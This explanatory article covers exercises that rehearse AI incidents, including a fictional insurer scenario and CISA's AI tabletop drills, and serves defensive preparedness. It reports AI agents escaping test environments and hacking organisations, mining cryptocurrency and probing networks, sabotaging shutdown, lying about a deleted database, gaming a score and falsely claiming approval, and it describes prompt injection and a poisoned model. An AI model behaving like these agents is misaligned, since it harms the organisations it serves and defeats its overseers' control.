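# Organizational exercises that rehearse an AI system going wrong

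## What these exercises are and what they rehearse

In an organizational exercise, staff practice responding to an emergency. Companies and governments have long held such exercises for fires, storms, wars and cyberattacks. Some now also rehearse what they would do if an AI system broke down, came under an attacker's influence or began to act in ways nobody intended.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text, to keep its customer records current. One morning a support worker notices that the agent has changed the billing address on several hundred accounts without any customer asking, and is still changing more. A software update may have mixed up two fields, or somebody may have hidden an instruction in an email that the agent read. The agent may also be overwriting addresses because this clears error messages, which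 its training rewarded. Neither the support worker nor the engineer on duty can tell which, but they still have to decide whom to call and whether to stop the agent, which would also stop the day's orders.

An exercise puts people through a morning like that on purpose, with as much or as little of it real as the organizers choose.

### What is real in each format

In a tabletop exercise, staff sit in a room and discuss how they would respond to a fictional incident presented by a facilitator. They don't touch any equipment. These exercises usually last two to eight hours, according to Grance, Nolan and colleagues' *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (2006), a manual for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But the National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian government guide to AI tabletops, allows 60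 minutes for three to five people.

The simplest tabletops keep the scenario fixed. *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, describes more advanced ones in which players receive scripted messages that alter the scenario as they talk. Planners call these messages injects. In the billing-address case, an inject might be the news that nobody is answering the AI vendor's emergency number. The exercise's value depends largely on how hard the facilitator presses. If a participant offers to "check the policy", the National AI Centre wants the facilitator to ask which policy, who owns it and where to find it. An hour of this can expose a missing policy, but it can't show that the off switch works because nobody presses it.

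In a functional exercise, people do their own jobs, in real or near-real time, in a simulated version of their working environment. It often begins with a phone call that activates a plan. Controllers in a separate room then release injects from a timed list, and simulators play outsiders such as the police. One sample inject from Grance and colleagues is a report that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. People rarely think of such problems when they are only talking. At the company with the runaway agent, staff might revoke the agent's access on a copy of the system and restore yesterday's records while an observer times them.

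FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US government's general doctrine for exercises, uses "drill" only for practice of a single operation, such as revoking that access. In its terms, a functional exercise covers several functions together but usually only simulates the movement of people and equipment, while a full-scale exercise actually moves them and often involves several agencies.

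Wargames add real opponents. Players with competing aims make moves, and an umpire or a set of rules decides the results. FEMA has a broader category, the "game", which also includes cooperative play, and it notes that designers can either script the consequences of a move in advance or decide them during play. No actual equipment is at risk. If one team plays a thief who has taken over the agent, the team playing the company can no longer assume that the thief will wait while it decides how to respond.

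The last family of exercises tests the system itself through fault injection, which means deliberately introducing an error to see how a system responds. On a game day, staff respond to faults that colleagues have injected into real or realistic systems at a scheduled time. Chaos engineering uses controlled fault experiments on running systems, each testing a stated prediction that service will hold up. The method comes from Netflix, where Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) defined it in *Chaos Engineering* as experimenting on a distributed system "to build confidence in its capability to withstand turbulent conditions in production", where "production" means the live service that customers use.

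Even in a live exercise, part of the fault may be simulated. Netflix cannot switch off a whole region of Amazon's data centers, so its engineers redirect traffic as though the region had failed. Experiments in production may also be less common than the definition of chaos engineering suggests. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering practice, found fewer sources discussing them than discussing the method's other core principles.

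None of this fault work would count as an exercise under NIST's manual. Grance and colleagues use "test" for measuring whether a system works, for instance by cutting its power, and "exercise" for people working through a plan away from the live system. The distinction is useful, but a game day combines the two, since the fault is in the machinery and the people on duty have to deal with it. That overlap helps when rehearsing failures of AI agents, because stopping an agent takes both a working switch and an employee who knows they may use it.

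The table compares the formats and gives the effort each one takes rather than its cost, which depends on whose time it uses. Its figures for tabletop and functional exercises come from Grance and colleagues, except for the one-hour session and its two weeks of preparation, which come from the National AI Centre.

| Format | Usual length | Participants | Cost | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
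| Tabletop exercise | 1 to 8 hours | Managers, operating staff or both; a facilitator and a note-taker | Low: one to three months of planning, or about two weeks for a 60-minute session | Whether people know the plan, their roles and who decides |
| Functional exercise | Several hours to several days | Staff in their own jobs; a director, controllers, observers and simulators | Higher: three to six months of planning | Whether staff can carry out the procedures, and how fast |
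| Wargame | Set by the design | Usually two or more teams, with an umpire or fixed rules | Moderate: rules to write, no equipment to move | How decisions hold up against an opponent who adapts |
| Game day or chaos experiment | From a minute to continuous running | Engineers and on-call staff | Engineering time, plus some risk of a real outage | Whether the system, its alarms and its fallbacks work under a given fault |

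A fallback, in the last row, is how work continues when a system is off or nobody can trust it. FEMA recommends a series of increasingly complex exercises over several years, though the types don't always have to follow a fixed order. Grance and colleagues are stricter about sequence and would usually hold a tabletop before a functional exercise. That sequence seems right for AI incidents too, because there is little point in timing how fast staff can shut down an agent before they have agreed on who may order a shutdown.

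### Where the formats come from

The formats developed in separate fields, which is one reason their terms are inconsistent. Wargames are the oldest. In the 1820s the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a map game in which opposing officers gave orders and an umpire decided the outcome.

Emergency services built their own tradition of drills, which the US federal government turned into written doctrine. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2007), an earlier edition, dates the first volume to 2002. The program is still active, and the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) requests public comment on its documentation.

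Computer security borrowed from emergency planning. NIST's 2006 manual, which the Department of Homeland Security sponsored, refers readers to the department's program for additional types of exercise. By then, NIST's rules required federal agencies to exercise or test their contingency plans and incident response at least once a year.

Netflix engineers were changing a live service hundreds of times a day, so they could not follow the old advice to install reliable equipment and leave it alone. They wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly picks machines running the live service and shuts them down, but only during working hours, when people are there to respond. Netflix's post on the program's release dates from July 2012, according to the reference list of *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017). Basiri and colleagues report that every engineer at Netflix came to design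 routinely for the loss of a machine. This is the company's account of its own success, but the practice did spread, and the same engineers say that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook use similar techniques.

### Failure, compromise and misalignment

All of these traditions assume that the organizers know what kind of trouble they are rehearsing. That is harder to know with an AI system, because the same symptoms can have three different causes.

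An AI failure is a harmful error or outage that is not caused by an attacker or by the system pursuing a contrary aim. One of the National AI Centre's fictional scenarios involves such a failure, in which a chatbot called Sam makes customer service more efficient and then starts giving customers misleading information.

In an AI compromise, an outsider or insider gains influence over an AI system, its data or its credentials. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen without anyone breaking into the agent. An agent reads outside material, such as web pages or messages, as it works. An attacker can plant instructions in that material, which the agent then follows. Among the vulnerabilities in the data that agents handle, they list EchoLeak, which security researchers catalogued in 2025. They also caution that documented incidents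 remain few compared with the large academic literature, and that attackers still overwhelmingly prefer simpler methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. A realistic compromise scenario could therefore begin with a stolen login.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or methods that its developers and users did not intend. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an AI agent called ROME, describes one case. Early one morning, the cloud provider's firewall flagged a burst of violations coming from the servers on which the team was training the agent. The agent had probed the internal network, opened a connection to an outside computer that could let someone bypass the controls on incoming traffic, and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. None of its tasks called for this. Whether the agent *wanted* to mine cryptocurrency is debatable, and the report calls the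 behavior a side effect of training an agent to use tools, but the distinction hardly mattered to the people answering the alarm.

The team at first took the alarm for a conventional security incident, either a badly configured network control or an intruder. But the violations kept coming back across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team didn't see that the bad traffic coincided with moments when the agent was running code until they matched the firewall's timestamps against their training records.

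The three kinds of trouble look alike in the first hour because responders see only effects, such as altered records, odd traffic or a stopped service, and any of the three can produce them. A hijacked or misaligned agent may also be using the same valid login as a healthy one.

In July 2026 two companies investigated parts of the same incident for days without knowing it. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, described a break-in by an unknown "attacker" using AI agents. The company reported it to law enforcement. A day later the AI developer OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. By July 20 OpenAI had evidence that the agents were probably its own. They had escaped from a test environment, and OpenAI's technical report classes their behavior as misaligned. For Hugging Face it was still a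 break-in, so the right label depends partly on which organization is describing the incident. Earlier warnings at OpenAI had not made clear what kind of incident it was either. On July 4 heavy agent traffic knocked out an internal software store, and responders investigating the outage found an unauthorized user account and signs that someone or something had gained administrator-level control.

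A wrong guess about the cause matters because the remedies differ. Restoring yesterday's records and restarting the agent is a sensible response to a bug, but it leaves a poisoned email in the inbox for the agent to read again and doesn't change a habit the agent learned in training. Changing passwords shuts out a thief but not a misaligned agent, which will receive the new password with the rest of its settings.

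An organization can tell the causes apart only if somebody decided beforehand to collect the evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues want records of what an agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tools it used and which tasks it passed to other agents. They note that European law requires operators of some AI systems to keep logs for at least six months but does not specify those records, and six months may be too short for a compromise that an attacker builds up gradually. An exercise can reveal such a gap with little effort when the facilitator asks for the log and somebody has to find it.

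### Tests of the model, and AI as a helper

In a model-level evaluation, testers measure what an AI model can do or tends to do, apart from the organization that uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were undergoing one called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

Red-teaming a model is closely related to these exercises. Testers attack the model with hostile prompts or tempting tasks and look for harmful behavior. After its early-morning alarm, the ROME team built a red-teaming system that composed such tasks automatically. A developer can learn a good deal about an agent this way, but not whether the support worker with the several hundred wrong addresses knows whom to call. Security staff also use "red team" for people who attack an organization's defenses, and that older kind of red-teaming is much closer to a wargame.

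AI can also help run an exercise without being its subject. *ChaosEater* (2025) uses language models to automate chaos experiments on ordinary software. Similarly, a wargame about a border dispute rehearses diplomacy, even if a language model plays one of the governments. It rehearses an AI failure only if an AI system goes wrong within the story. AI can be both a tool and the subject in the same exercise. The National AI Centre acknowledges using AI to help generate its scenario concepts, one of which concerns a grant application, drafted with generative AI, that contains inaccurate citations.

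## Writing a scenario in which an AI system goes wrong

A scenario writer has to decide what the exercise is for before inventing an incident. In its exercise methodology, ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, has planners choose the objectives, scope and players before the scenario, and decide how to evaluate the exercise before it starts.

### From a decision to a debrief

The most useful objective for an AI incident exercise is usually to test one decision that the organization expects to find hard. "Test our readiness for AI risk" is too vague to build a scenario on. With an objective like "Find out whether the duty manager will stop the agent without waiting for the chief executive", the writer can work out who must attend and what they need to know. The decision can also involve several organizations, as in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence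 Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, which was held to find ways to share information about AI security incidents.

Next, the writer decides what really happened in the scenario and records it in a document that players never see. *Appendix E*, an Oregon state template for the people running an exercise, has a space for this "scenario ground truth", so that everyone who controls or evaluates the exercise works from the same account. *AI & Cyber* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes a tabletop exercise that the agency held in February 2025, during the Paris AI summit. ANSSI put the ground truth in a facilitators' briefing marked "Do not distribute to the players". The plot begins in "concealed time", before play starts. A state-backed group has broken into an AI supplier and poisoned the training data of a video-surveillance model. After an airport installs the model,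 the attackers show the airport's cameras a certain symbol, the model misbehaves, and a false alarm empties the airport.

The hidden truth also has to be possible. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend examining where an organization uses an AI system, how the system can affect the world and what it has permission to do. They propose this to prevent disasters, but scenario writers can use it to check a plot, for example by confirming that an agent that changes bank details in the story would have access to them.

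The writer can then work out what each player could have seen, and where. Customer service staff see complaints, engineers see error rates, and the finance team sees money leaving. Some evidence is missing because nobody collected it, and the writer should not invent a log to fill the gap. The Missouri State Emergency Management Agency's *HSEEP Situation Manual Template* restricts players to the plans and assets they already have, and writers should apply the same restriction to the evidence they provide.

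Planners use injects to release this evidence a piece at a time. The *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form*, from the Massachusetts state government, has boxes for the time, the person delivering the inject, the recipient, the objective it serves and the action the planners expect. If the writer can't fill in the expected action, the inject probably only adds atmosphere. A little atmosphere helps, though. Afnic, the registry for .fr internet addresses, took part in a French drill where players heard from a chairman who wanted results immediately and from an attacker who posed as a security firm and asked to enter the data center.

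Early injects can also support a wrong theory. In *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a scenario from Synergetic Solutions, a firm that sells such sessions, an AI agent changes hotel bookings overnight. Players first suspect an oddly worded customer request, then a programming mistake, then a new version of the model. An hour in, they learn that somebody used the agent's login before the request existed. Under the ground rules, some reports will prove wrong, but the narrator never misleads players. This matters because players who expect tricks from the facilitator stop reasoning about the evidence.

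At each decision point, the facilitator ends the discussion and asks for an answer, preferably by a deadline set in the story. The wording of the question strongly affects whether participants have to make a decision. ANSSI attached guiding questions to its injects, including one on how suppliers and customers could better share information about vulnerabilities. That suited an event meant to get AI and security specialists talking, but participants could answer it without committing to anything. Synergetic Solutions has the facilitator ask whether the team will stop the agent, what will break if it does, and who decides that this is acceptable.

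The debrief, the discussion straight after play, also needs to be planned before the exercise. Observers need to know which decisions to time and write down. It helps to have players record what they believe at each decision point, before the facilitator reveals the truth, because afterward most people will remember having suspected it.

### What AI adds to the plot

Most of this procedure would also work for an exercise about a flood or a stolen laptop. AI adds some difficulties of its own, which the writer should build into the scenario.

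The cause of an AI incident may stay uncertain for hours. ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, a summary of the discussions at the French exercise, reports that participants found it harder to tell an attack from a malfunction when AI was involved, and wanted mixed teams of specialists to investigate. Early injects should therefore fit at least two causes.

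The fault may also disappear when someone tries to reproduce it. The French participants noted how hard it is to find the exact word or input that triggers a vulnerability. An engineer who tested ANSSI's airport model without the symbol would have found nothing wrong. A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated.

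An AI agent can act faster than people can meet to decide on a response. In the hotel scenario, the agent makes 214 changes in 75 minutes, or one every 21 seconds, while the staff are asleep. A tabletop exercise hides this speed because the scenario can stand still while the team discusses a question for ten minutes. One remedy is for the facilitator to keep a running count of the damage where everyone can see it.

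Logs may be missing or belong to someone else. ANSSI concluded that designers must plan from the start to record an AI system's decisions and any changes to the model. A customer without those records depends on the supplier for facts and often for the repair. According to the participants, a corrected model can disrupt a customer's extra training, so the supplier may offer stronger filters or a temporary replacement instead. In an inject, the supplier can be honest but late, incomplete or wrong. A writer can also make the supplier's help useless, as RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* did by introducing an equally capable rival model with few safety limits.

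Finally, the AI system's own account of events may be false. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, then created more than 4,000 fake user records. When asked about it, the assistant falsely said that nobody could restore the old data, which delayed the recovery. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret this as a rudimentary form of self-preservation. The incident can be explained without that interpretation, and a scenario writer needs only the false answer and the delay it caused.

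### A worked example: the claims agent

Everything in this example is fictional. Calder Mutual insures homes and cars. Its claims agent, which runs on a supplier's model, handles 4,000 claims a day between 8 am and 6 pm. The agent may approve claims of up to $5,000 and must refer larger ones to staff. It normally refers 600 a day, the most that Calder's 40 adjusters can handle at 15 each. Calder sends approved payments in a single batch at 4 pm.

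The exercise tests who will hold back payments or stop the agent, and on what evidence. Stopping the agent would leave about 3,400 claims untouched each day.

In the hidden truth, the agent has been recording large losses as several small claims since Monday evening. A burst pipe that cost $7,200 becomes a plumbing claim for $3,100 and a flooring claim for $4,100, and neither goes to staff. On Monday at Calder, the supplier installed an update, somebody used the agent's login from an unfamiliar address, and the operations manager began showing the agent a daily score for the share of claims it closes without staff. Before the session, the writer chooses which one of these caused the splitting. The operations manager's briefing card mentions the score, but the manager has no reason to bring it up unless somebody asks what changed.

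The story opens on Wednesday. A display on the wall counts wrongly approved losses, and the count rises by six for every ten minutes of story time. If nobody acts, the 4 pm batch will include payments on 360 of them.

| Story time | Inject | Who receives it | Decision it forces | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:10 am | The adjusters' queue is nearly empty. The agent referred 240 claims yesterday instead of 600. | Adjusters' team leader | Is this an incident, and who leads? | Name a lead and a record-keeper. Check a sample of yesterday's approvals. |
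| 9:40 am | In a sample of 50 approvals, 5 are parts of losses above $5,000. The agent's note on each reads "within limit". | Head of claims | Stop the agent, hold its payments or carry on? | Hold the agent's approvals out of the 4 pm batch. State what a full stop would cost and who may order it. |
| 10:30 am | On a test copy of the agent, all five losses go to staff correctly. | Engineer | Does this clear the agent? | List every difference between the test copy and the live system first. |
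| 11:15 am | The supplier writes that Monday's update did not affect referrals. Detailed logs will take two working days. | Supplier manager | Wait for the supplier? | Ask in writing for the logs to be kept and the older version made ready. Decide about payments without waiting. |
| 12:00 noon | Asked about the splitting, the agent replies that the operations team approved it on Monday. | Operations manager | Accept the explanation? | Look for the approval, find none, and ask what else changed on Monday. |
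| 1:30 pm | Somebody used the agent's login from an unfamiliar address at 5:40 pm on Monday. | Security analyst | Cancel the login now or save evidence first? | Copy the access records and the agent's instructions, then replace the login within minutes. |
| 3:15 pm | Forty customers in today's batch are in hotels after a flood and need money tonight. | Head of claims | Release all, some or none of the payments? | Have adjusters check those 40 by hand and release the sound ones. Record who signed. |

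The test copy behaves well in every version of the story because it runs the older software, uses its own set of instructions and has no score. The engineer's result at 10:30 therefore does not rule out any of the three causes.

If a team stops the agent at 9:40, the facilitator should allow it. The count on the wall then stops changing, but by 3:15 about 1,900 claims are waiting and the customers in hotels are angrier.

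### Three endings to the same day

After the last decision, the facilitator opens an envelope containing the cause.

Suppose the faulty update was the cause. The new software treats every invoice as a separate claim, even for small losses that never needed a referral, and the unfamiliar login belonged to the supplier's technician. Calder can return to the older version, test it on a few hundred held claims and resume that evening, with staff checking a sample. It still has to rejoin the split claims, review the large ones and agree with the supplier on who pays for the mistakes.

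If a thief had hijacked the credential, returning to the older version would not help. In this version of the scenario, the thief used the agent's login to add a paragraph to its instructions, telling it to handle invoices separately, and then filed false claims. Payments for thirty-one of the split losses go to the same four bank accounts. Calder has to shut the thief out, delete the paragraph, ask the banks to freeze those accounts, call the police and find out which customer records the login could open. According to ANSSI, participants in the French exercise also recommended cutting a compromised system off from the internet but leaving its power on, so that the evidence survives.

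In the remaining version, the agent is gaming its score. The only change to its instructions was the addition of the score, and the login was again the technician's. The agent splits a loss only when the total would exceed $5,000, and stops when the engineer hides the score. Restoring older software or changing the password wouldn't help, and ordering the agent to stop splitting claims might only lead it to another shortcut. Calder should take away the agent's power to approve payments, drop the score, and enforce the limit in the payment system by adding up everything it pays for one loss. Staff then need to look for other shortcuts, such as fraud warnings that the agent marked as resolved, without relying on its notes. Since the score was Calder's own idea, the supplier may owe nothing.

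Holding the payments was right in all three versions, so evaluators should give it more credit than a lucky guess about the cause. They should also note who asked for evidence that would distinguish between the causes. For example, a player could ask at 10 am whether the agent was splitting small losses too, or who last edited its instructions. The facilitator should answer from the envelope, even though the answer may reveal the cause before lunch.

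### The Australian kit

Writing something like the Calder story takes days, and many organizations will start with a ready-made scenario. The National AI Centre's kit, released in January 2026, contains three: the misleading chatbot, the flawed grant application, and "The invisible shortlist", in which an AI tool for screening job applicants raises concerns about fairness, transparency and discrimination. Staff, executives and board members can take part together, and the National AI Centre says they need no technical knowledge.

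The hour follows a fixed schedule, with ten minutes for the briefing, ten for a first discussion, thirty for injects and ten to agree on actions. Players read about essential AI practices beforehand but see the scenario only on the day. By the end, the group should have identified up to three governance problems and one to three actions it could realistically take in the next few months. These low limits are probably wise, since a list of thirty findings tends to have nobody responsible for it.

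The strongest part of the guide describes how players avoid the question. In the chatbot scenario, they may want to fix the tool or blame the vendor, and the facilitator has to bring them back to who was accountable and how anyone would notice harm to customers. In the grant application scenario, they may be tempted to play the problem down because the outcome was good. In both scenarios, the facilitator steers the discussion away from individual fault.

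The National AI Centre also has facilitators steer discussion away from how the AI works. This makes an hour-long session manageable for people who aren't engineers, but it keeps a team from practicing how to tell a fault from a break-in. None of the three outlines includes an attacker or an agent that acts without a person approving each step. ANSSI had a crisis-management expert and an AI security specialist lead each group together. The Calder exercise would need a similar pair, because someone has to answer when a player asks what is in the access log.

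### Warning signs as injects

A writer who wants the AI itself to cause the trouble needs evidence that staff could plausibly notice. In the IST paper, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for military attack, and list seven possible warning signs of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. A writer can turn the traces they describe into injects, though the paper isn't an exercise kit. The injects below are invented for Calder.

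| Warning sign | What might show it | A possible inject at Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming: pursuing other aims while appearing to comply | Missing or inconsistent reasoning records, invented justifications | The reasoning record is blank for every split claim and complete for the rest. |
| Manipulation | Behavior that changes with how easily a person gives way | The agent sends its doubtful cases to one new adjuster, who approves nearly all of them. |
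| Deception | Different answers in tests and in real use, or to different users | An auditor and an engineer receive different totals for the same day. |
| Self-preservation | Concealed errors, resistance to correction or shutdown | Staff correct a rule, and the old behavior is back by morning. |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Odd requests to other software, unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests | The agent requests permission to edit bank details, which its work has never required. |
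| Goal misgeneralization: pursuing a mistaken version of the goal it was trained on | Targets met by harmful or unintended means | The share of claims closed without staff reaches a record while complaints double. |
| Model and behavior drift | Unlogged changes to the model, a slow decline in accuracy or compliance | Referrals have fallen slightly every week for three months. |

The paper's warning levels, from 0 to 5, can help writers pace a scenario. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. Two or more signs in the same system can point to level 3, and three or more in a single case to level 4. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues meant the levels to describe AI risk in general, not events at a single insurer. Still, adding a second sign to the first builds tension better than jumping from a wrong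 payment to a national emergency.

The cause is rarely clear from these traces. Either a thief or a careless update could produce the request to edit bank details. An inject should therefore report only the request and let the players decide whether to call it "loss of control".

Many of the paper's examples also come from experiments rather than ordinary use. In one, from Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced such sabotage, but some models still did it. This could become an inject in which the off switch shows success while approvals keep arriving. The writer would first have to explain how Calder's agent could reach the switch.

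### Realism and the forced plot

Exercise rules can keep players from disputing the premise. Missouri SEMA has players assume that the scenario is plausible and that events occur as presented. Without such a rule, a skeptical engineer could spend the hour arguing that the incident could never happen. But the rule also makes it hard for players to challenge a bad plot, so objections have to be raised before the exercise. *Cyber Exercise Scenario Development* (2024), from the European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO), ends its five-step process by validating the scenario. ANSSI started from a published risk analysis and checked its scenario against how organizations actually deploy AI.

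Realism also has drawbacks. Real incidents contain long stretches in which nothing happens, and the decisive log may turn up after everyone has gone home. A two-hour exercise has to compress this, which does no harm as long as participants still face the same decision.

A scenario is less useful when its writer has already decided what the players should conclude. A writer who believes that every AI agent needs an off switch can make each milder measure fail until somebody asks for one. The players will leave convinced, but they will have learned only what the writer already thought. In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, then added foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough to human-level AI. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown*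 (2025) concluded that present crisis plans may not cope with such speed and ambiguity, and quoted a participant who said there was no plan or manual for any of it. That may well be true, but a scenario with so many emergencies would leave almost any group feeling unprepared, so the feeling is weak evidence about the plans.

Severity is the easiest part of a scenario to exaggerate. Stix and colleagues sort losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. Calder's trouble is a deviation at most. That level of severity suits an insurer, since its staff can affect the outcome and will recognize their own jobs in the story. A government might have good reason to rehearse a bounded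 loss of control. Once a strict loss of control has happened, participants have no decisions left to practice, so an exercise about it would have to stop before then.

Letting organizers edit a scenario also involves a trade-off. The National AI Centre wants its injects used as written and its core scenarios left unchanged, which stops a manager from quietly removing the awkward part and makes sessions easier to compare. Afnic reports that local organizers in the French drill could alter ANSSI's injects or add their own, which brings the story closer to the systems that players run. For an AI incident, it seems better to let organizers adapt technical details, such as which logs exist and who can reach the supplier, but the awkward decision should stay as written.

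The writer can test a draft by asking someone who disagrees with them to mark, at each decision point, what the team could do to change the next inject. At Calder, for example, holding the payments keeps the money in the company, and stopping the agent replaces bad approvals with a backlog. If the reader finds no such choices, the draft is a briefing, and sending it as a memo would save time.

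## Cybersecurity drills that include AI incidents

Many organizations that use AI agents already hold cybersecurity drills, so the easiest way to rehearse an AI incident is to add one to the next drill. The right people already know each other, someone maintains the list of phone numbers, and the lawyers understand why they have to be there. But cybersecurity drills assume that an attacker caused the problem. In the drills that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the US Army have described publicly, AI is mostly something an enemy uses or breaks into.

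### Two exercises in 2024

In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. CISA lists OpenAI, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services, Palantir and several AI security firms among the companies. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice also took part.

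Participants worked through a simulated cyber incident in an AI-enabled system. The incident was evidently a compromise, since the security company Palo Alto Networks, which took part, described simulating "the compromise of a critical AI system". According to CISA, the organizers wanted to learn what information companies and government could share, how companies respond when an incident unfolds in several stages, and where their plans fall short. Four hours divided among 50 people is less than five minutes each, which is enough time to reveal communication problems, such as two organizations each waiting for the other to call, but not to test whether either can repair a damaged model.

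Scale AI hosted the second exercise in San Francisco in September 2024, and the simulated incident took place in financial services. This time CISA brought in companies that run critical infrastructure and were building AI into their own operations. These companies could report effects that AI suppliers don't see. For example, a bank might see wrong payments while its AI supplier sees strange requests to the model, and it may take both observations to recognize an attack. About 150 specialists took part across the two exercises, so the second was probably the larger.

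CISA was already developing a playbook when the first exercise took place. The agency drew material from the June session and used the September session to test a draft with some of the intended users. It published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities and what CISA may do after receiving it, but companies still need their own plans for stopping an agent.

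It is sensible to test a draft plan on the people who will use it. Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts*, a participant's account, credits the second exercise with making the playbook practical. This is hard for outsiders to check. In September 2025, CISA's page on the series offered the scenario for the first exercise but not the second, and it had no after-action report. The page still described the playbook as forthcoming, although it had been published eight months earlier.

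### Misuse without an intruder

CISA based the playbook's definition of an AI incident on three traditional aims of computer security: confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody alters it improperly) and availability (the system works when people need it). An event qualifies if, without lawful authority, it endangers any of these in an AI system, in other systems that the AI enables or in the information these systems hold.

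The definition fits a break-in well, but it is less clear whether it fits an incident with no intruder. In the version of the Calder Mutual story where the agent splits claims to improve its score, the agent uses only its own login and the powers Calder gave it. Its false entries damage the integrity of Calder's records, which meets that part of the definition. But Calder authorized the agent to approve small claims, and every claim it approves is within its limit.

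Calder could reply that permission to use a system doesn't include permission to defeat its purpose, and most employers would say the same about a clerk. But US law has sometimes separated access from purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who looked up a license plate for money had not exceeded authorized access under the federal computer-crime statute, because he was entitled to use the database. CISA's definition is separate from that statute, but the case shows how much can depend on what "authority" means.

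The 2025 definition probably covers a misbehaving agent that falsifies or leaks data, but it may not cover one that only uses money or computing power for the wrong purposes. For example, the ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining, taken by itself, used processing power without corrupting anyone's records.

CISA and its partners have since moved toward covering such cases. In May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on adopting AI agents, written with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance has five categories of risk, which include "behavior risks" and risks from an agent's privileges and from its design and configuration.

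In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published a definition for incidents without an intruder. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported that over the summer, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. The three agencies responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which recommends ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the government's new term for advanced AI. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, and those actions compromise the policies or controls that keep the agent within its task or under human oversight.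 The policies can be implicit, so the definition can apply at Calder even though nobody had explicitly forbidden splitting a burst pipe in two.

The table applies both definitions to the three possible causes of Calder's trouble.

| Cause at Calder | AI incident under the 2025 playbook? | Control incident under the 2026 practices? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty update makes the agent treat every invoice as a separate claim | Doubtful: the records are wrong, but nobody acted without authority | Probably: nobody told the agent to get around the limit |
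| A thief uses the agent's login to change its instructions | Yes | No: an adversary directed the agent |
| The agent splits claims to improve its score | Doubtful: the agent used powers it legitimately held | Yes, if the harm is "significant" |

Together the definitions cover all three causes. But applying the newer one requires knowing whether an adversary was involved, and nobody at Calder knows that at 9:40 on Wednesday morning. A company with a separate plan for each kind of incident could lose an hour choosing between them. To test for this in an exercise, the facilitator can ask, well before the cause is known, which plan the team is following and whom it would notify.

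The October practices also suggest decisions to rehearse. According to Johnson, the agencies want companies to write "shut down policies" for taking a model or a test offline, and they want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks. They also want testers to look for ways agents might leave notes for one another, and not to rely only on other AI systems to watch the agents. An exercise could begin with an engineer finding one of those notes while the monitoring AI reports no problems.

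CISA's role has become less certain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that the agency was missing from public discussions of the new task force. Experts warned that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. Organizations that planned around the 2025 playbook should use their next drill to check that its contacts still respond.

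### What "information sharing" leaves out

Joseph Lucas, who works on AI security and took part in CISA's exercise effort, thought the agency had done a great job and should hold more exercises. But he argued in *Thoughts*, his notes on the exercise, that "information sharing" is too broad a problem. A cloud provider, a seller of security products and the Justice Department hold different information and want different things from each other. Members of the same group may also be each other's customers, suppliers or competitors. Lucas suggested that the obstacle may be a belief that sharing carries more risk than benefit, rather than the lack of a channel.

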